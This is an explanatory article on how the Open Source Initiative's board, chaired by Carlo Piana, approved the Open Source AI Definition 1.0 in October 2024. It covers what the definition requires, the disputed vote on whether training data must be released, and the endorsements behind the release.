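# Carlo Piana and the Open Source Initiative board's approval of the Open Source AI Definition 1.0

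## What does the Open Source AI Definition require, and who is Carlo Piana?

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a standard for deciding whether an AI system counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit that has maintained the corresponding standard for software since 1998, released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. OSI's board had approved the text the day before on a motion by its chair, the Italian lawyer Carlo Piana. Two years later, OSI's website still lists version 1.0, and OSI has begun a series of meetings on the definition's future (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

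The Open Source AI Definition broadly requires a maker who wants to call an AI system open source to publish the numbers the system learned in training, the code that produced them and a thorough account of the training data. The maker does not always have to publish the data itself, and much of the argument over the definition has been about that exception.

### What OSI does for software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and which a compiler usually turns into a form that a computer can run. Someone who has only the compiled form can use the program but will find it very hard to change. The label "open source" dates from a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced it would release the source code of its web browser. According to the Open Source Initiative (OSI, 2006), the people at the meeting wanted a name for the practical,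 business-minded case for sharing code, to distinguish it from the more philosophical and political "free software". Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded OSI later that month. Its Open Source Definition (OSD) was a revision of guidelines that Perens had first drafted for Debian, a volunteer-built operating system.

Most of the OSD's ten criteria concern a program's licence. The licence must let people redistribute the program, sell it as part of a larger package and make modified versions. It may not exclude any person, group or field of work, so a licence that bars business use or genetic research fails. OSI checks licences against these criteria but does not inspect the programs themselves. It keeps a list of the licences that pass, and governments and standards bodies refer to it.

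Criterion 2, by contrast, concerns what the developer hands over. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires the program to come with its source code, in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Without this wording, a developer could publish deliberately scrambled code, or the output of an intermediate processing step, and claim to have met the requirement. OSI's stated rationale is that programs cannot evolve unless people modify them, so modifying them has to be easy.

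### Why a trained model has no obvious source code

The preferred form is much less clear for a machine-learning model. The maker collects data, writes code to process it and writes more code to run the training. Training then sets the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads source code. Yet an engineer who wants to adapt a model often starts from the weights and trains them a little further on new data, which doesn't require the original dataset. An engineer who wants to remove something from the original data and train again needs that data and the training code. The preferred form could therefore arguably include the weights, the code and the data.

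In *What is Open Source AI* (2025), Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, gave this uncertainty as one of OSI's reasons for writing a separate definition. He said that AI is not "programmed", so OSI did not know what criterion 2 meant for it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel, developers can read its source code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running program from that code. A large language model acquires its behaviour during training, and even its makers struggle to reproduce the result of a training run. OSI concludes that training data does not play the same role for a model as source code does for a program. Some commenters rejected this conclusion in a 2024 Open Source Initiative forum thread about draft 0.0.9 of the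 definition.

### The approved text

The minutes of the board meeting of 27 October 2024, which the Open Source Initiative (2024) published, contain the definition in full. To qualify, a maker must offer an AI system under terms, and in a way, that grant four freedoms taken from the older Free Software Definition:

- to use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission";
- to study "how the system works and inspect its components";
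- to modify it "for any purpose, including to change its output";
- to share it "with or without modifications, for any purpose".

These conditions alone are demanding. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 model, as a commenter quoted it in the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum, requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A licence with that term doesn't grant the freedom to use, and neither would one that forbids some dangerous or distasteful application. The definition has no safety or ethics requirements, and OSI regards responsible development as a separate matter.

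The four freedoms apply to all kinds of AI systems, and OSI took its description of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Exercising the freedoms requires access to the preferred form for making modifications. For a machine-learning system, that form must include data information, code and parameters.

Data information means "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system", enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The maker must fully describe all the training data, including any that it cannot share. The description must cover the data's origin, scope and characteristics, and how it was obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered. The maker must also list all training data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

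The definition requires "the complete source code used to train and run the system". This code must fully specify how the maker processed and filtered the data and trained the system. It includes settings and supporting tools such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a language model works with. This is stricter than the rule for software, since criterion 2 of the OSD has never required anyone to release a compiler. According to OSI, developers can do without any particular compiler because compilers follow common standards, but training code has no such standard.

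The parameters are the weights and other configuration settings. According to the board's text, these "might include" checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, and the final state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The examples for code use "must" instead, so a maker who releases only the final weights probably satisfies the parameters requirement.

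Code must come under OSI-approved licenses, while data information and parameters must come under "OSI-approved terms". The definition uses the looser word because it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers parameters. If it does not, there may be nothing to license, so the definition leaves the legal mechanism open. According to the Open Source Initiative, any terms for parameters must still secure all four freedoms, and the parameters must come with an explicit statement that they are freely available. Makers may also require modified versions to be released under the same terms, as some software licenses do.

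Even products described only as "Open Source models" or "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and code. Companies very often publish weights alone, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that OSI wants. Mozilla's page prints the ten criteria of the OSD next to this finding, but the demand for a data recipe comes from the OSAID. When OSI's volunteers tested the definition, they judged that OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and EleutherAI's Pythia met it, though OSI does not treat those results as certificates and will not review individual AI systems.

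Accounts of the definition may follow different versions. In the launch press release from the Open Source Initiative (2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla praised a requirement for enough information about the training data to let someone skilled "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data". That wording comes from draft 0.0.8, circulated earlier in 2024. The version the board approved uses "build" instead of "recreate" and omits the phrase about the same or similar data. Another late change made the text stricter. The first release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* called for "a detailed description" of the training data, while version 1.0 calls for "the complete description".

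### An example: a medical model

A hypothetical company trains a model to help doctors assess photographs of skin lesions. It uses text and pictures from a crawl of the public web and pays a medical publisher for 200,000 images. Two hospitals also give it access to 40,000 patients' records, which privacy law forbids it to share. If the company wants to call the model open source, its obligations depend on the kind of data.

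| Training data | What the company must publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public web crawl | The complete description, and a list of the data with where to obtain it | Its own stored copy, on a literal reading |
| Images licensed for a fee | The complete description, and a list of the images with where to obtain them, including for a fee | The image files |
| Hospital records | The complete description, including how the company obtained, selected, labelled and filtered the records | The records themselves |

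Some pages in a web crawl carry licences that let anyone copy and republish them, while others are only publicly viewable. The board's text treats both the same and requires only a list with locations. OSI's answers to frequently asked questions go further and require makers to share open training data, meaning data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare. Maffulli's slides likewise include "the actual dataset, when allowed" among the requirements, and the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) presents a description as the substitute when distribution is impossible. All three are OSI's own summaries, but they require more than the text the board adopted. A company that published a careful list of web addresses and no files could cite the approved wording in its defence.

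Lists of web addresses also become outdated as pages disappear, so a list that was complete at release may be half useless a few years later. OSI acknowledges this problem and treats the written description as a fallback for data that becomes unavailable.

For the licensed images, the company names the publisher and identifies what it bought, and a competitor can buy the same set. OSI compares this to open hardware, where a published design may call for a part the builder has to buy. The model can be open source even if rebuilding it is expensive.

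The exception exists for data like the hospital records. The company publishes no patient data, but it must explain where the records came from, which patients it selected, what fields each record contains, who assigned the diagnoses and what it removed. Under OSI's standard, this description should allow another hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

Even if the company withholds the records, it must still release the code and the weights. The scripts that cleaned the hospital data and removed names are part of the code, so they need an OSI-approved licence like the rest. The weights must be available to everyone on approved terms, and the company may not limit them to research or reserve commercial diagnosis for itself.

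A second hospital that downloads the release can train the existing weights further on its own patients' records. It can also drop the private records and train a new model on the web data and the purchased images, which OSI mentions as a way to get a system with fully available data. It is hard to say whether that new model would be "substantially equivalent", because the definition gives no measure of equivalence. If the original model's performance depended mostly on the 40,000 patient records, a skilled person without comparable records may get a much worse model, however good the description is. The draft wording about "the same or similar data" at least indicated that the skilled person would have something comparable to train on. The approved text leaves this to interpretation, though OSI's remark about a hospital using its own patients suggests that OSI still expects that person to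 have comparable data.

### Carlo Piana

Piana is a Milan lawyer who has specialised in information technology law for more than 25 years. He founded Array, a law firm for information technology and free and open source software. For over a decade he was general counsel of the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software freedom. His best-known case from that period was the European antitrust litigation against Microsoft, in which he represented FSFE and the Samba Team, developers of free software for networks that include Windows machines. According to OpenForum Europe, the dispute lasted ten years and led Microsoft to open up its protocols. The Open Source Initiative's profile *Carlo Piana* also mentions his advice to Debian and the Blender Foundation, and his role as a founder and editor of a law review on free and open source software. Before the OSAID, he had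 worked on data as well as code. According to OpenForum Europe's nomination, he advised an open data hub in Bolzano and advised the region of Sardinia on its open data strategy.

*2022 OSI Board Election Results* (Open Source Initiative, 2022) records that OpenForum Europe, an OSI affiliate, nominated him for the board and that the affiliates elected him in March 2022. He became chair on 9 October 2023, succeeding Catharina Maracke, who called him her "long-term friend and mentor" in *A personal letter from Catharina Maracke, Chair of the Open Source Initiative* (2023). In September 2024 the board elected Tracy Hinds to succeed him from 1 November, with Piana seconding the motion, according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2024). He was still chair when OSI released version 1.0, a few days before the handover. He stayed on as a director, and his current term runs until March 2028.

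## How did OSI staff under Stefano Maffulli draft the definition?

Maffulli became OSI's first executive director in 2021. Under him, OSI began work on the definition in 2022 by interviewing people for Deep Dive: AI, a programme of six podcast episodes and four online panels. In a report in early 2023, OSI concluded that software licensing alone could not cover an AI system. A series of 18 webinars with 37 speakers followed that September.

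Maffulli did not want OSI to write the definition in private. In All Things Open's *For the good of us all*, he called the older definitions of free software and open source "works of lone genius" from a time when few people were paying attention. AI already had millions of users and the attention of legislators. OSI first proposed a slow process that would run through 2024 and end in 2025, like the one that produced version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence. According to OSI, its partners all worried that this was too long, and that in the meantime "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning or EU regulators would define it themselves. The board then set a deadline of October 2024.

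People disagreed about training data from the first meeting, in June 2023. Twelve people, including Maffulli and three board members, met for four hours at Mozilla's offices in San Francisco. Most thought the definition should not limit what people may use a system for. But the Open Source Initiative's *Towards a definition of "Open Artificial Intelligence"* (2023) describes the group as "soundly divided" on how transparent makers should be about training data.

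That autumn OSI hired Do Big Good, a consultancy for co-design, in which people affected by a decision help make it. Its founder, Mer Joyce, became the facilitator. OSI's *Mer Joyce* describes her as an independent consultant hired to lead the co-design. She ran workshops, compiled the votes and wrote up the results, which she and OSI staff turned into numbered drafts that anyone could comment on. Maffulli hosted 21 public town halls between January and October 2024, defended the drafts on OSI's forum and convened one of the working groups.

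The first task was to adapt the four freedoms to AI. Participants in workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa drafted and edited the wording in October and November 2023, and version 1.0 keeps it almost unchanged. OSI did not publish the participants' names, and later acknowledged this as an "omission in transparency". Some discussion at the time also took place on a closed mailing list. In *We heard you*, a forum thread from September 2024, one participant recalled asking for documentation of the process and being told that transparency was not a priority.

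Other people objected that they could not travel to workshops. After one more in-person session, OSI moved the work online, and a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for outreach in other parts of the world. More than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries took part. OSI estimates that 31% were developers of open source AI, 46% deployers and 90% end users, with many in more than one category. Over 30% were women, transgender or nonbinary. One volunteer, Rahmat Akintola, who leads a women's machine-learning group in Accra, joined a working group after Do Big Good contacted organisations in sub-Saharan Africa. She later presented the draft definition at a machine-learning conference in Dakar.

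### The working-group vote

In early 2024 OSI set up four working groups to study one system each: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV. Llama 2 was Meta's language model, released under a restrictive licence. BLOOM came from an open science project but also had a restrictive licence. Pythia came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and had a permissive licence. OpenCV is an open source library for computer vision. OSI's final list has 32 members across the four groups. The Llama 2 group included two Meta employees, who took part in a personal capacity, according to the group's report, which OSI published.

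Each group worked from a list of components that a developer might release, such as training code, datasets, parameters and research papers. The list came from an early version of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. For each component, members judged separately whether a person needed it to use, study, modify or share the system. They put their initials next to each "yes" on a public spreadsheet, so one member could give a component up to four votes.

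Joyce added up the votes from all four groups and worked out the mean number per component, µ. She then sorted the components into five bands by comparing their totals with µ. Open Source Initiative's *Report on working group recommendations*, which she posted on 1 March, gave this ranking:

| Band | Votes | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| Required | At least 2µ | Training, validation and testing code; code for running the model; architecture; parameters; supporting libraries and tools |
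| Likely required | 1.5µ to 2µ | Data preprocessing code |
| Maybe required | µ to 1.5µ | Training datasets; testing datasets; usage documentation; research paper |
| Likely not required | 0.5µ to µ | Model card; evaluation code; validation and benchmarking datasets; other data documentation |
| Not required | Under 0.5µ | Data card; evaluation results; technical report |

By OSI's count, training datasets received 20 votes: 13 for studying a system, 6 for modifying it, 1 for using it and none for sharing it. They ended up in the middle band partly because Joyce added the votes for all four freedoms together. Nobody can run a model without the code for running it, so that code received votes under several freedoms. Training data matters mostly for studying and modifying, so it was likely to score lower even if every member thought it essential for those two.

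The ranking left open what "maybe" meant. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris and a member of the Llama 2 group, asked how OSI would decide. Joyce answered that for draft 0.0.6 "we drew the line after 'likely required'", because votes dropped sharply there and it "felt like a reasonable place". Joyce and presumably OSI staff therefore chose the cut-off for the components the members had voted on. OSI later described the line as arbitrary and said it was drawn to test a hypothesis.

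Draft 0.0.6, published on 10 March, therefore did not require training datasets. It called for documentation of the data, although the working groups had ranked that below the datasets. In the Open Source Initiative's April *Report of working group document review*, Joyce proposed adding five items about the data to the checklist, including its origin and how the maker cleaned it. Pam Chestek, who had attended the San Francisco meeting as a board member, asked why an AI system should need documentation when the Open Source Definition doesn't require any. The reply was that data is central to AI systems, so the definition had to account for it if it did not require the datasets. The drafters' reasoning, more than the vote, led to what later became "data information".

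### Did the line catch the right systems?

OSI wanted to know whether a definition that didn't require developers to release training data would admit Pythia while excluding Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Phi-2. EleutherAI had released nearly everything about Pythia, making it one of the most open models available, but its training data, a collection called the Pile, had gone offline after a copyright complaint in the United States. A strict data requirement could therefore have disqualified it.

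Volunteers reviewed 13 systems, mostly in May 2024. For each required component, they had to find the legal document covering it and judge whether that document let people use, study, modify and share the component. Where possible, at least one reviewer had no connection with the system, though the LLM360 project certified its own models.

Most reviewers couldn't finish their reviews, and the Open Source Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* describes spreadsheets full of blanks. The code for one system might be in several repositories, and its documentation might be spread over technical reports and blog posts. Two Google employees who reviewed OLMo wrote that there was no "one and done" place to find everything. They also did not feel equipped to judge whether terms for things other than software complied with open source principles. In slides for a June town hall, the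 Open Source Initiative (2024) acknowledged that much of the analysis remained incomplete. Joyce asked the systems' makers to fill in the gaps, but later reported little further progress without their help.

OSI nevertheless published a list of results:

- **Passed:** Pythia, OLMo, Google's T5, and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder.
- **Would pass with a different licence:** BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon.
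- **Failed for lack of required components:** Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

StarCoder2 is on the list but wasn't in the set of 13, while Arctic, OpenCV and Viking were in the set but have no published verdict. Falcon's result also changed. While draft 0.0.8 was current, OSI wrote in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that Falcon would fail for not sharing data information, even with a suitable licence. Joyce used an outside list of how open various language models were to classify Mixtral as a failure, because its makers had not released their preprocessing code under an approved licence.

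On these results the answer to OSI's question was yes, but the test was weak. OSI already knew which systems it hoped to admit and exclude when it checked that the draft sorted them that way. The reviewers checked for documents and licences, and the reports do not describe anyone trying to rebuild a model from the published information. One forum member asked for examples of people doing so, even with a toy model. Someone, evidently an organiser, replied that OSI could not properly test whether the listed components were sufficient if expert volunteers could not find them.

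Maffulli noticed that developers who released their training and preprocessing code also tended to release their datasets. He took this as support for the draft, since requiring the code seemed to get the data released too. But the same pattern means that a rule requiring the datasets would have classified most of these systems the same way. The two rules would give different results only in a case like Pythia, whose data had been public and then disappeared.

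### Johnston's recount

The vote became a public dispute in September 2024, shortly before OSI announced the first release candidate. In Open Source Initiative's *We heard you*, OSI staff listed the objections they had heard and asked people to stop repeating them. Sam Johnston, a Debian developer who wanted mandatory training data, replied that the working groups had already voted for it. OSI staff answered with their count of 20 votes and called Joyce's statistics "pretty solid". Johnston then counted the votes by hand:

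| Training datasets needed to | BLOOM | OpenCV | Pythia | Llama 2 | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| study the system | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| modify it | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| use it | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| share it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **All four freedoms** | **11** | **10** | **4** | **3** | **28** |

The missing eight votes were negative. Members of the Llama 2 group could enter −1 for a component they thought unnecessary, and OSI had subtracted those votes from the totals of the other three groups, which had no such option. A member who thought training data was necessary for studying a model but not for running it could enter +1 for the first and −1 for the second, and the two would cancel out. Johnston found that Zacchiroli had entered 49 negative votes across all components, more than the rest of the group combined. This astonished Zacchiroli, who had consistently voted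 that people need training data to study and modify a model. He wrote that if Johnston was right, the voting system "was nonsense".

OSI conceded the point and apologised. Joyce explained that she had dropped the −1 option after the Llama 2 group because it made voting too complicated. OSI says it removed the negative votes, counted again and got the same results.

Johnston's own figures support this for training datasets. His totals average about 19.6 votes across 27 components, so the 28 votes for training datasets are roughly 1.4 times the mean. That is still "maybe required", though close to the next band. Johnston suggested merging training and testing data, which would have added four votes and brought the total to around the cut-off, so the result depended partly on how finely the list divided the components. The drop in votes that Joyce had used to place the line also looks smaller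 after the recount, with 35 votes for preprocessing code and 28 for training datasets.

Another of Johnston's arguments is weaker. He pointed out that the draft required training, validation and testing code even though that code received only 25 votes, fewer than the training datasets did. But the Llama 2 and Pythia groups had voted on training code separately and given it 13 more votes.

Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, reports Johnston's broader charge that OSI ignored working groups that had favoured open training data. The charge is partly right. Four of the five members named in Open Source Initiative's *Report from Pythia working group* thought people needed the training data to study the model, as did five of nine in the BLOOM group. But only six people across all the groups thought the data was necessary for modifying a system, and the "preferred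 form" test that OSI took from software is about modification. Zacchiroli's description of a 50/50 split seems fairer than either side's claim to have won the vote.

### Was voting the wrong method?

Johnston also thought OSI shouldn't have put the question to a vote. He preferred "rough consensus", the practice of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, in which a group has to address an objection on its merits and can't dismiss it just because a large majority disagrees. He wrote that you can't "vote butter out of a pound cake". Another commenter, with a background in statistics, argued that the meaning of the freedoms to study and modify a model determines what people need to exercise them, so experts' preferences shouldn't decide it.

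Maffulli replied that the co-design process "was not supposed to be democratic". He said it was meant to include a wide range of interests, and that the vote had only produced a working hypothesis for the later tests. He agreed with Zacchiroli that the results did not show a consensus. A survey of about 30 people can reasonably be used to form a working hypothesis, but OSI had relied on the vote more heavily in its earlier defence of draft 0.0.8. It had called data information "a solution that came out of the co-design process" and said that reviewers in that process ranked training datasets below training code and data transparency. The vote did rank datasets below training code, but it ranked data documentation below the datasets, which is hard to reconcile with OSI's claim about transparency.

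Zacchiroli thought the voting argument was mostly a distraction. He considered the decision not to require training data a political one that OSI was entitled to make, and asked only that OSI stop attributing it to a consensus in the working groups. He wanted the plain label "open source AI" to require training data, perhaps with a second tier for systems without it, but he later endorsed version 1.0.

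### The Paris workshop and OSI's own review

OSI's last event on the subject before the release was a workshop on training data in Paris on 10 and 11 October 2024. Joyce facilitated. The 18 participants, who included Maffulli and Zacchiroli, came from 15 countries and discussed how makers should design and license datasets and how governments should regulate them. They worked from a draft white paper by Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a think tank. On the first day they collected ideas and voted on priorities, and on the second they wrote proposals in small groups.

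The workshop could have little effect on the definition. The first release candidate was already public, and OSI described the white paper as "complementary to, but not contingent on" the release. Participants were to comment on a revised version of the white paper in early November, after the board had approved version 1.0 of the definition.

After the release, OSI surveyed people about the process. According to its *Feedback Report*, only nine replied, all of them deeply involved, so the survey reveals little about people who had dropped out or never joined. In its own review, OSI acknowledges that the rapid pace "occasionally hindered consensus building". Some companies told OSI that they had no time to get an official position approved by their management, even though their employees were taking part as volunteers. Others disengaged because they found the process too open-ended. OSI had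 accepted feedback only in public, which made the drafting more transparent but disadvantaged organisations that could not comment publicly.

In his OSI farewell post, *Keep changing*, Maffulli defended the process as the broadest possible given the urgency and OSI's limited staff, budget and time. In its review, OSI recommends a longer timeline with pauses for reflection for future work, which is closer to the plan it gave up in 2023.

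## What did the board ask for, and how did it approve version 1.0?

OSI gave up its planned 2025 finish partly out of fear that EU regulators would define open source AI first. That fear had some basis. Cailean Osborne, an Oxford researcher in the Pythia working group, noted in feedback to OSI that the EU's AI Act sets requirements and exceptions for providers of open source AI without defining it. Osborne also hoped that the co-design process would continue.

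OSI's account gives no month for the 2025 finish, so the board could have cut anything from about three months to more than a year. The account doesn't date the decision either. According to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2023), Maffulli advised the board in October 2023 to invest in the AI definition the following year instead of expanding its programmes. Piana had just taken over as chair. By February 2024 version 1.0 was "on track", according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2024). The board passed the formal resolution with the October deadline on 21 June, about four months before that deadline.

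### The June resolution

Thierry Carrez, the board's vice-chair, moved the resolution, which appears in minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2024). It told the staff and the board's AI Committee to propose a definition by the in-person meeting in Raleigh. The definition had to:

- have the support of stakeholders, including deployers of AI, end users and subjects (people affected by AI decisions);
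- provide positive examples of AI systems;
- be "rooted in current practice";
- provide a reference for interested parties.

Pamela Chestek abstained, and Josh Berkus and Aeva Black voted against. The eight other directors present, including Piana, presumably voted in favour. Berkus and Black had proposed and seconded Piana as chair nine months earlier, according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2023). The June minutes record no reasons for their opposition or for Chestek's abstention.

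Because the board asked for positive examples, the definition couldn't be so strict that no existing system met it. But this didn't settle the argument over training data, since some existing systems would also have met a rule requiring the datasets.

The demand for support was looser, since the resolution didn't set a required number of supporters or a limit on opposition. The list of groups also kept changing. The June text doesn't mention developers, although OSI's later account of the board's conditions does. By October the board's wording covered developers, deployers, researchers, users and subjects. OSI's website listed six groups, including regulators and people who write licences.

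### The AI Committee

The AI Committee began as a plan for looking after the definition once it was finished. In January 2024, Black said the board would want a structured way to check legal documents against the definition, as it already had for software licences (Open Source Initiative minutes, 2024). Directors sent a first proposal back for revision in February. In March, Piana moved to approve the committee's charter, and everyone present agreed (Open Source Initiative minutes, 2024).

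By June, the board expected the committee to help propose the definition as well. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also makes the committee responsible for approving the stable version, but the board ultimately voted on the text itself.

On 20 September, five weeks before that vote, the board appointed Sayeed Choudhury as the committee's chair, with Chestek and Piana as board representatives. The motion let the committee change its own charter and membership as needed to maintain the definition (Open Source Initiative, 2024). Piana therefore sat on the committee responsible for proposing the definition and chaired the board that would approve it. Choudhury and Chestek were also directors, so the committee was hardly an independent check on the board.

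### Evidence of support and a record of objections

In August and September, the board discussed what information it would need before it could approve a release. Its October resolution lists what the board expected to receive: the text, support from the stakeholder groups, the objections and disagreements, and a report on the process. The board did not put the definition to a vote of OSI's members.

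The Open Source Initiative published a short list of objections, deliberately without commentary. Most concern data. Some people wanted makers to release all training data, including the data used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Others wanted version numbers on datasets, or a requirement that outsiders be able to reproduce a system from the developer's original data, scripts and logs. One suggestion was that makers who couldn't release the original data might provide synthetic data with a clear explanation. The rest are complaints about the co-design process.

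The list gives no names or numbers, so a reader can't tell how many people wanted mandatory training data. It also contains no replies to the objections. The directors may have had more detail. They can't have had the published report in its present form on 27 October, because it mentions the launch press release and comments on a white paper in early November.

In September Berkus, who had opposed the June resolution, proposed a mediation team to handle complaints about conduct at the town halls and in-person events. The board agreed and appointed Anne-Marie Scott as its representative on the team.

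### Did the endorsements meet OSI's target?

OSI's website set a numerical target that the June resolution did not contain. The first release candidate needed support from at least two representatives of each of the six stakeholder groups, and the stable version needed at least five per group. The launch list in OSI's report uses different headings:

| Heading | Institutions | Number |
|---|---|---|
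| Developers | EleutherAI, Common Crawl, George Washington University's open source office, LLM360, LINAGORA, Women in Machine Learning and Data Science Accra | 6 |
| Deployers | Mozilla Foundation, Mercado Libre, SUSE, Kaiyuanshe, Eclipse Foundation | 5 |
| End users | Bloomberg, Open Infrastructure Foundation, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM), Nextcloud, sysarmy | 5 |
| Subjects | Digital Public Goods Alliance, OpenForum Europe | 2 |
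| Academia | Open source offices at Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech and Washington University | 3 |

The list alone doesn't show whether OSI met its target. It has only two subjects, and no headings for regulators or licence creators. But the target was for "reps", who could be individuals, and the list also names 13 individuals without sorting them into groups. Some of them might count as subjects or licence creators. OSI also called the list on its website "partial" in its press release. At least eight of the 13 individuals had served in OSI's working groups, so their support is weak evidence of opinion outside the process.

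The shortage of subjects matters because the June resolution named them specifically. OSI's examples of subjects are people who have been refused a loan and artists or writers whose work ends up in a system. Advocates for such people also count, which is presumably why two organisations that promote open technology were counted as subjects. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does touch on the interests of people affected by AI when it argues that data information should help users find and remove unwanted bias in a model. But most of the statement is about keeping "open source" a yes-or-no question, and it adds that some aspects of the definition need further work.

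OpenForum Europe had also nominated Piana for his seat on the board. Its *OFE nominates Carlo Piana to the OSI Board of Directors* describes him as "a long-standing friend of OFE" and a fellow of its academy. It later nominated another director, Gaël Blondelle, according to its *Gael Blondelle nominated by OFE as a candidate to the OSI Board*. Blondelle worked for the Eclipse Foundation, one of the listed deployers. Choudhury directed the Carnegie Mellon office, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The OSI board expands, adding two new seats*, and OpenInfra Foundation board minutes list Carrez among the foundation's own people. Four of the nine directors who approved version 1.0 therefore had ties to organisations on the launch list. These ties make the list weaker evidence of support from outside OSI's usual circle, though there is nothing improper in them and open source is a small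 field.

Some endorsements were also less than full approval of the final text. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had recruited supporters on the web page for the first release candidate, offering to add their organisations to the press release for version 1.0. In OSI's longer, ungrouped list, *Endorser organizations*, Kaiyuanshe says it supports that release candidate, and Bloomberg supports OSI's "initial efforts to begin establishing a clearer definition". The Open Source Business Alliance, a German trade association also listed there, seems to have endorsed a different rule from the one OSI adopted. It wrote that the underlying data must be available, with synthetic or aggregated datasets as acceptable alternatives. The approved text contains neither the general requirement nor those alternatives.

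### The vote on 27 October

The board met in person for the first time since the COVID pandemic, in Raleigh at about 8:30 on a Sunday morning. Nine directors attended: Piana, Carrez, Chestek, Blondelle, Choudhury, Scott, Tracy Hinds, Justin Colannino and Chris Aniszczyk. Berkus and Catharina Maracke were absent, and Maffulli attended as a guest.

Piana thanked the directors and staff and wished the incoming chair a successful term. After the board approved the previous month's minutes, Piana moved to adopt the definition. Hinds seconded the motion, and everyone else approved. The board then thanked Maffulli and Joyce for their work. The formal meeting lasted just over an hour.

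The Open Source Initiative minutes record no discussion of the text or the objections to it. The directors may have discussed both at length, that morning or earlier, but the minutes don't show what persuaded them.

Neither director who had opposed the June resolution took part in approving version 1.0. Berkus was absent, and Black had left the board. The Open Source Initiative's December board minutes list Black's seat as empty. Chestek, who had abstained in June, approved the definition. Berkus and Maracke abstained in November when the board approved the October minutes, but this isn't a sign of dissent about the definition. Carrez and Colannino also abstained from approving minutes in December, after missing the November meeting.

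All Things Open (2024) had already advertised that OSI would unveil the stable release in Raleigh, and had listed a presentation by Maffulli. The directors voted the day before the launch. They could still have voted no, but a delay would have been awkward by then.

### Piana's statement and the handover

Maffulli announced version 1.0 on the morning of Monday 28 October, according to the free and open source software news site FOSS Force. In the Open Source Initiative's press release, Piana called the co-design process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair". He said the process had adhered to the board's principles and that the leadership and staff "followed our directives faithfully". He also said the board was confident that the definition met the standards of the Open Source Definition and the four freedoms.

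Piana's statement is mostly right about the directives. The staff delivered a text on time, with examples of systems that passed, though their evidence of support from subjects was thin. The word "fair" is harder to accept without qualification, because OSI later acknowledged that taking feedback only in public had put some stakeholders at a disadvantage. The statement doesn't mention training data or argue for its claim that the definition meets the older standards.

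Hinds took over as chair a few days later. The board had arranged the handover in September, so it was not a reaction to the release. Hinds presided at the next meeting, on 22 November, according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative.

### What other directors said on 29 October

The day after the release, directors answered questions at All Things Open for 45 minutes before about 30 people, with Joyce moderating. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, Brockmeier's (2024) report for the Linux news site LWN, lists Hinds, Carrez, Chestek, Choudhury, Blondelle and Scott as the directors present. Piana is not on that list, so the reasons given at the session are those of other directors.

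Brockmeier told the directors that many people felt OSI had chased a "shiny ball nobody asked it to chase", and that they had lost trust in it as a result. Hinds answered that people had demanded a definition: "we need this yesterday". She also said the board felt the community's disappointment and needed to repair the relationship. Choudhury said legislators were already using the term "open-source AI" without defining it, and asked what other group was better placed to define it. Blondelle saw the work as a defence of the original Open Source Definition. He said vendors were calling things open source that clearly weren't, and he thought OSI would have lost ground if it had not acted.

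These are reasons for OSI to publish a definition soon. They don't explain why the definition should leave out a general requirement to release training data, because a stricter one could have served the same purposes.

Carrez said the board had started without a strong position and that he was "very sympathetic" to the dissenters. But he had come to see the goal as repeating in AI the success of open source software, and thought some critics were simply trying to apply the rules they knew from software. He also argued that rebuilding a model isn't a practical goal for open source AI if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it, and that cheaper ways of adapting models were developing quickly.

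Two readers objected to Carrez's argument in the comments below Brockmeier's article. One wrote that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that those are the models that help people understand how AI works. The other recalled that few people had computers and compilers in the early days of open source, and thought OSI was weakening its values to suit temporary limits. Another difficulty is that the argument is against requiring that outsiders be able to rebuild a model, but a researcher can search a published dataset for errors or bias without retraining anything.

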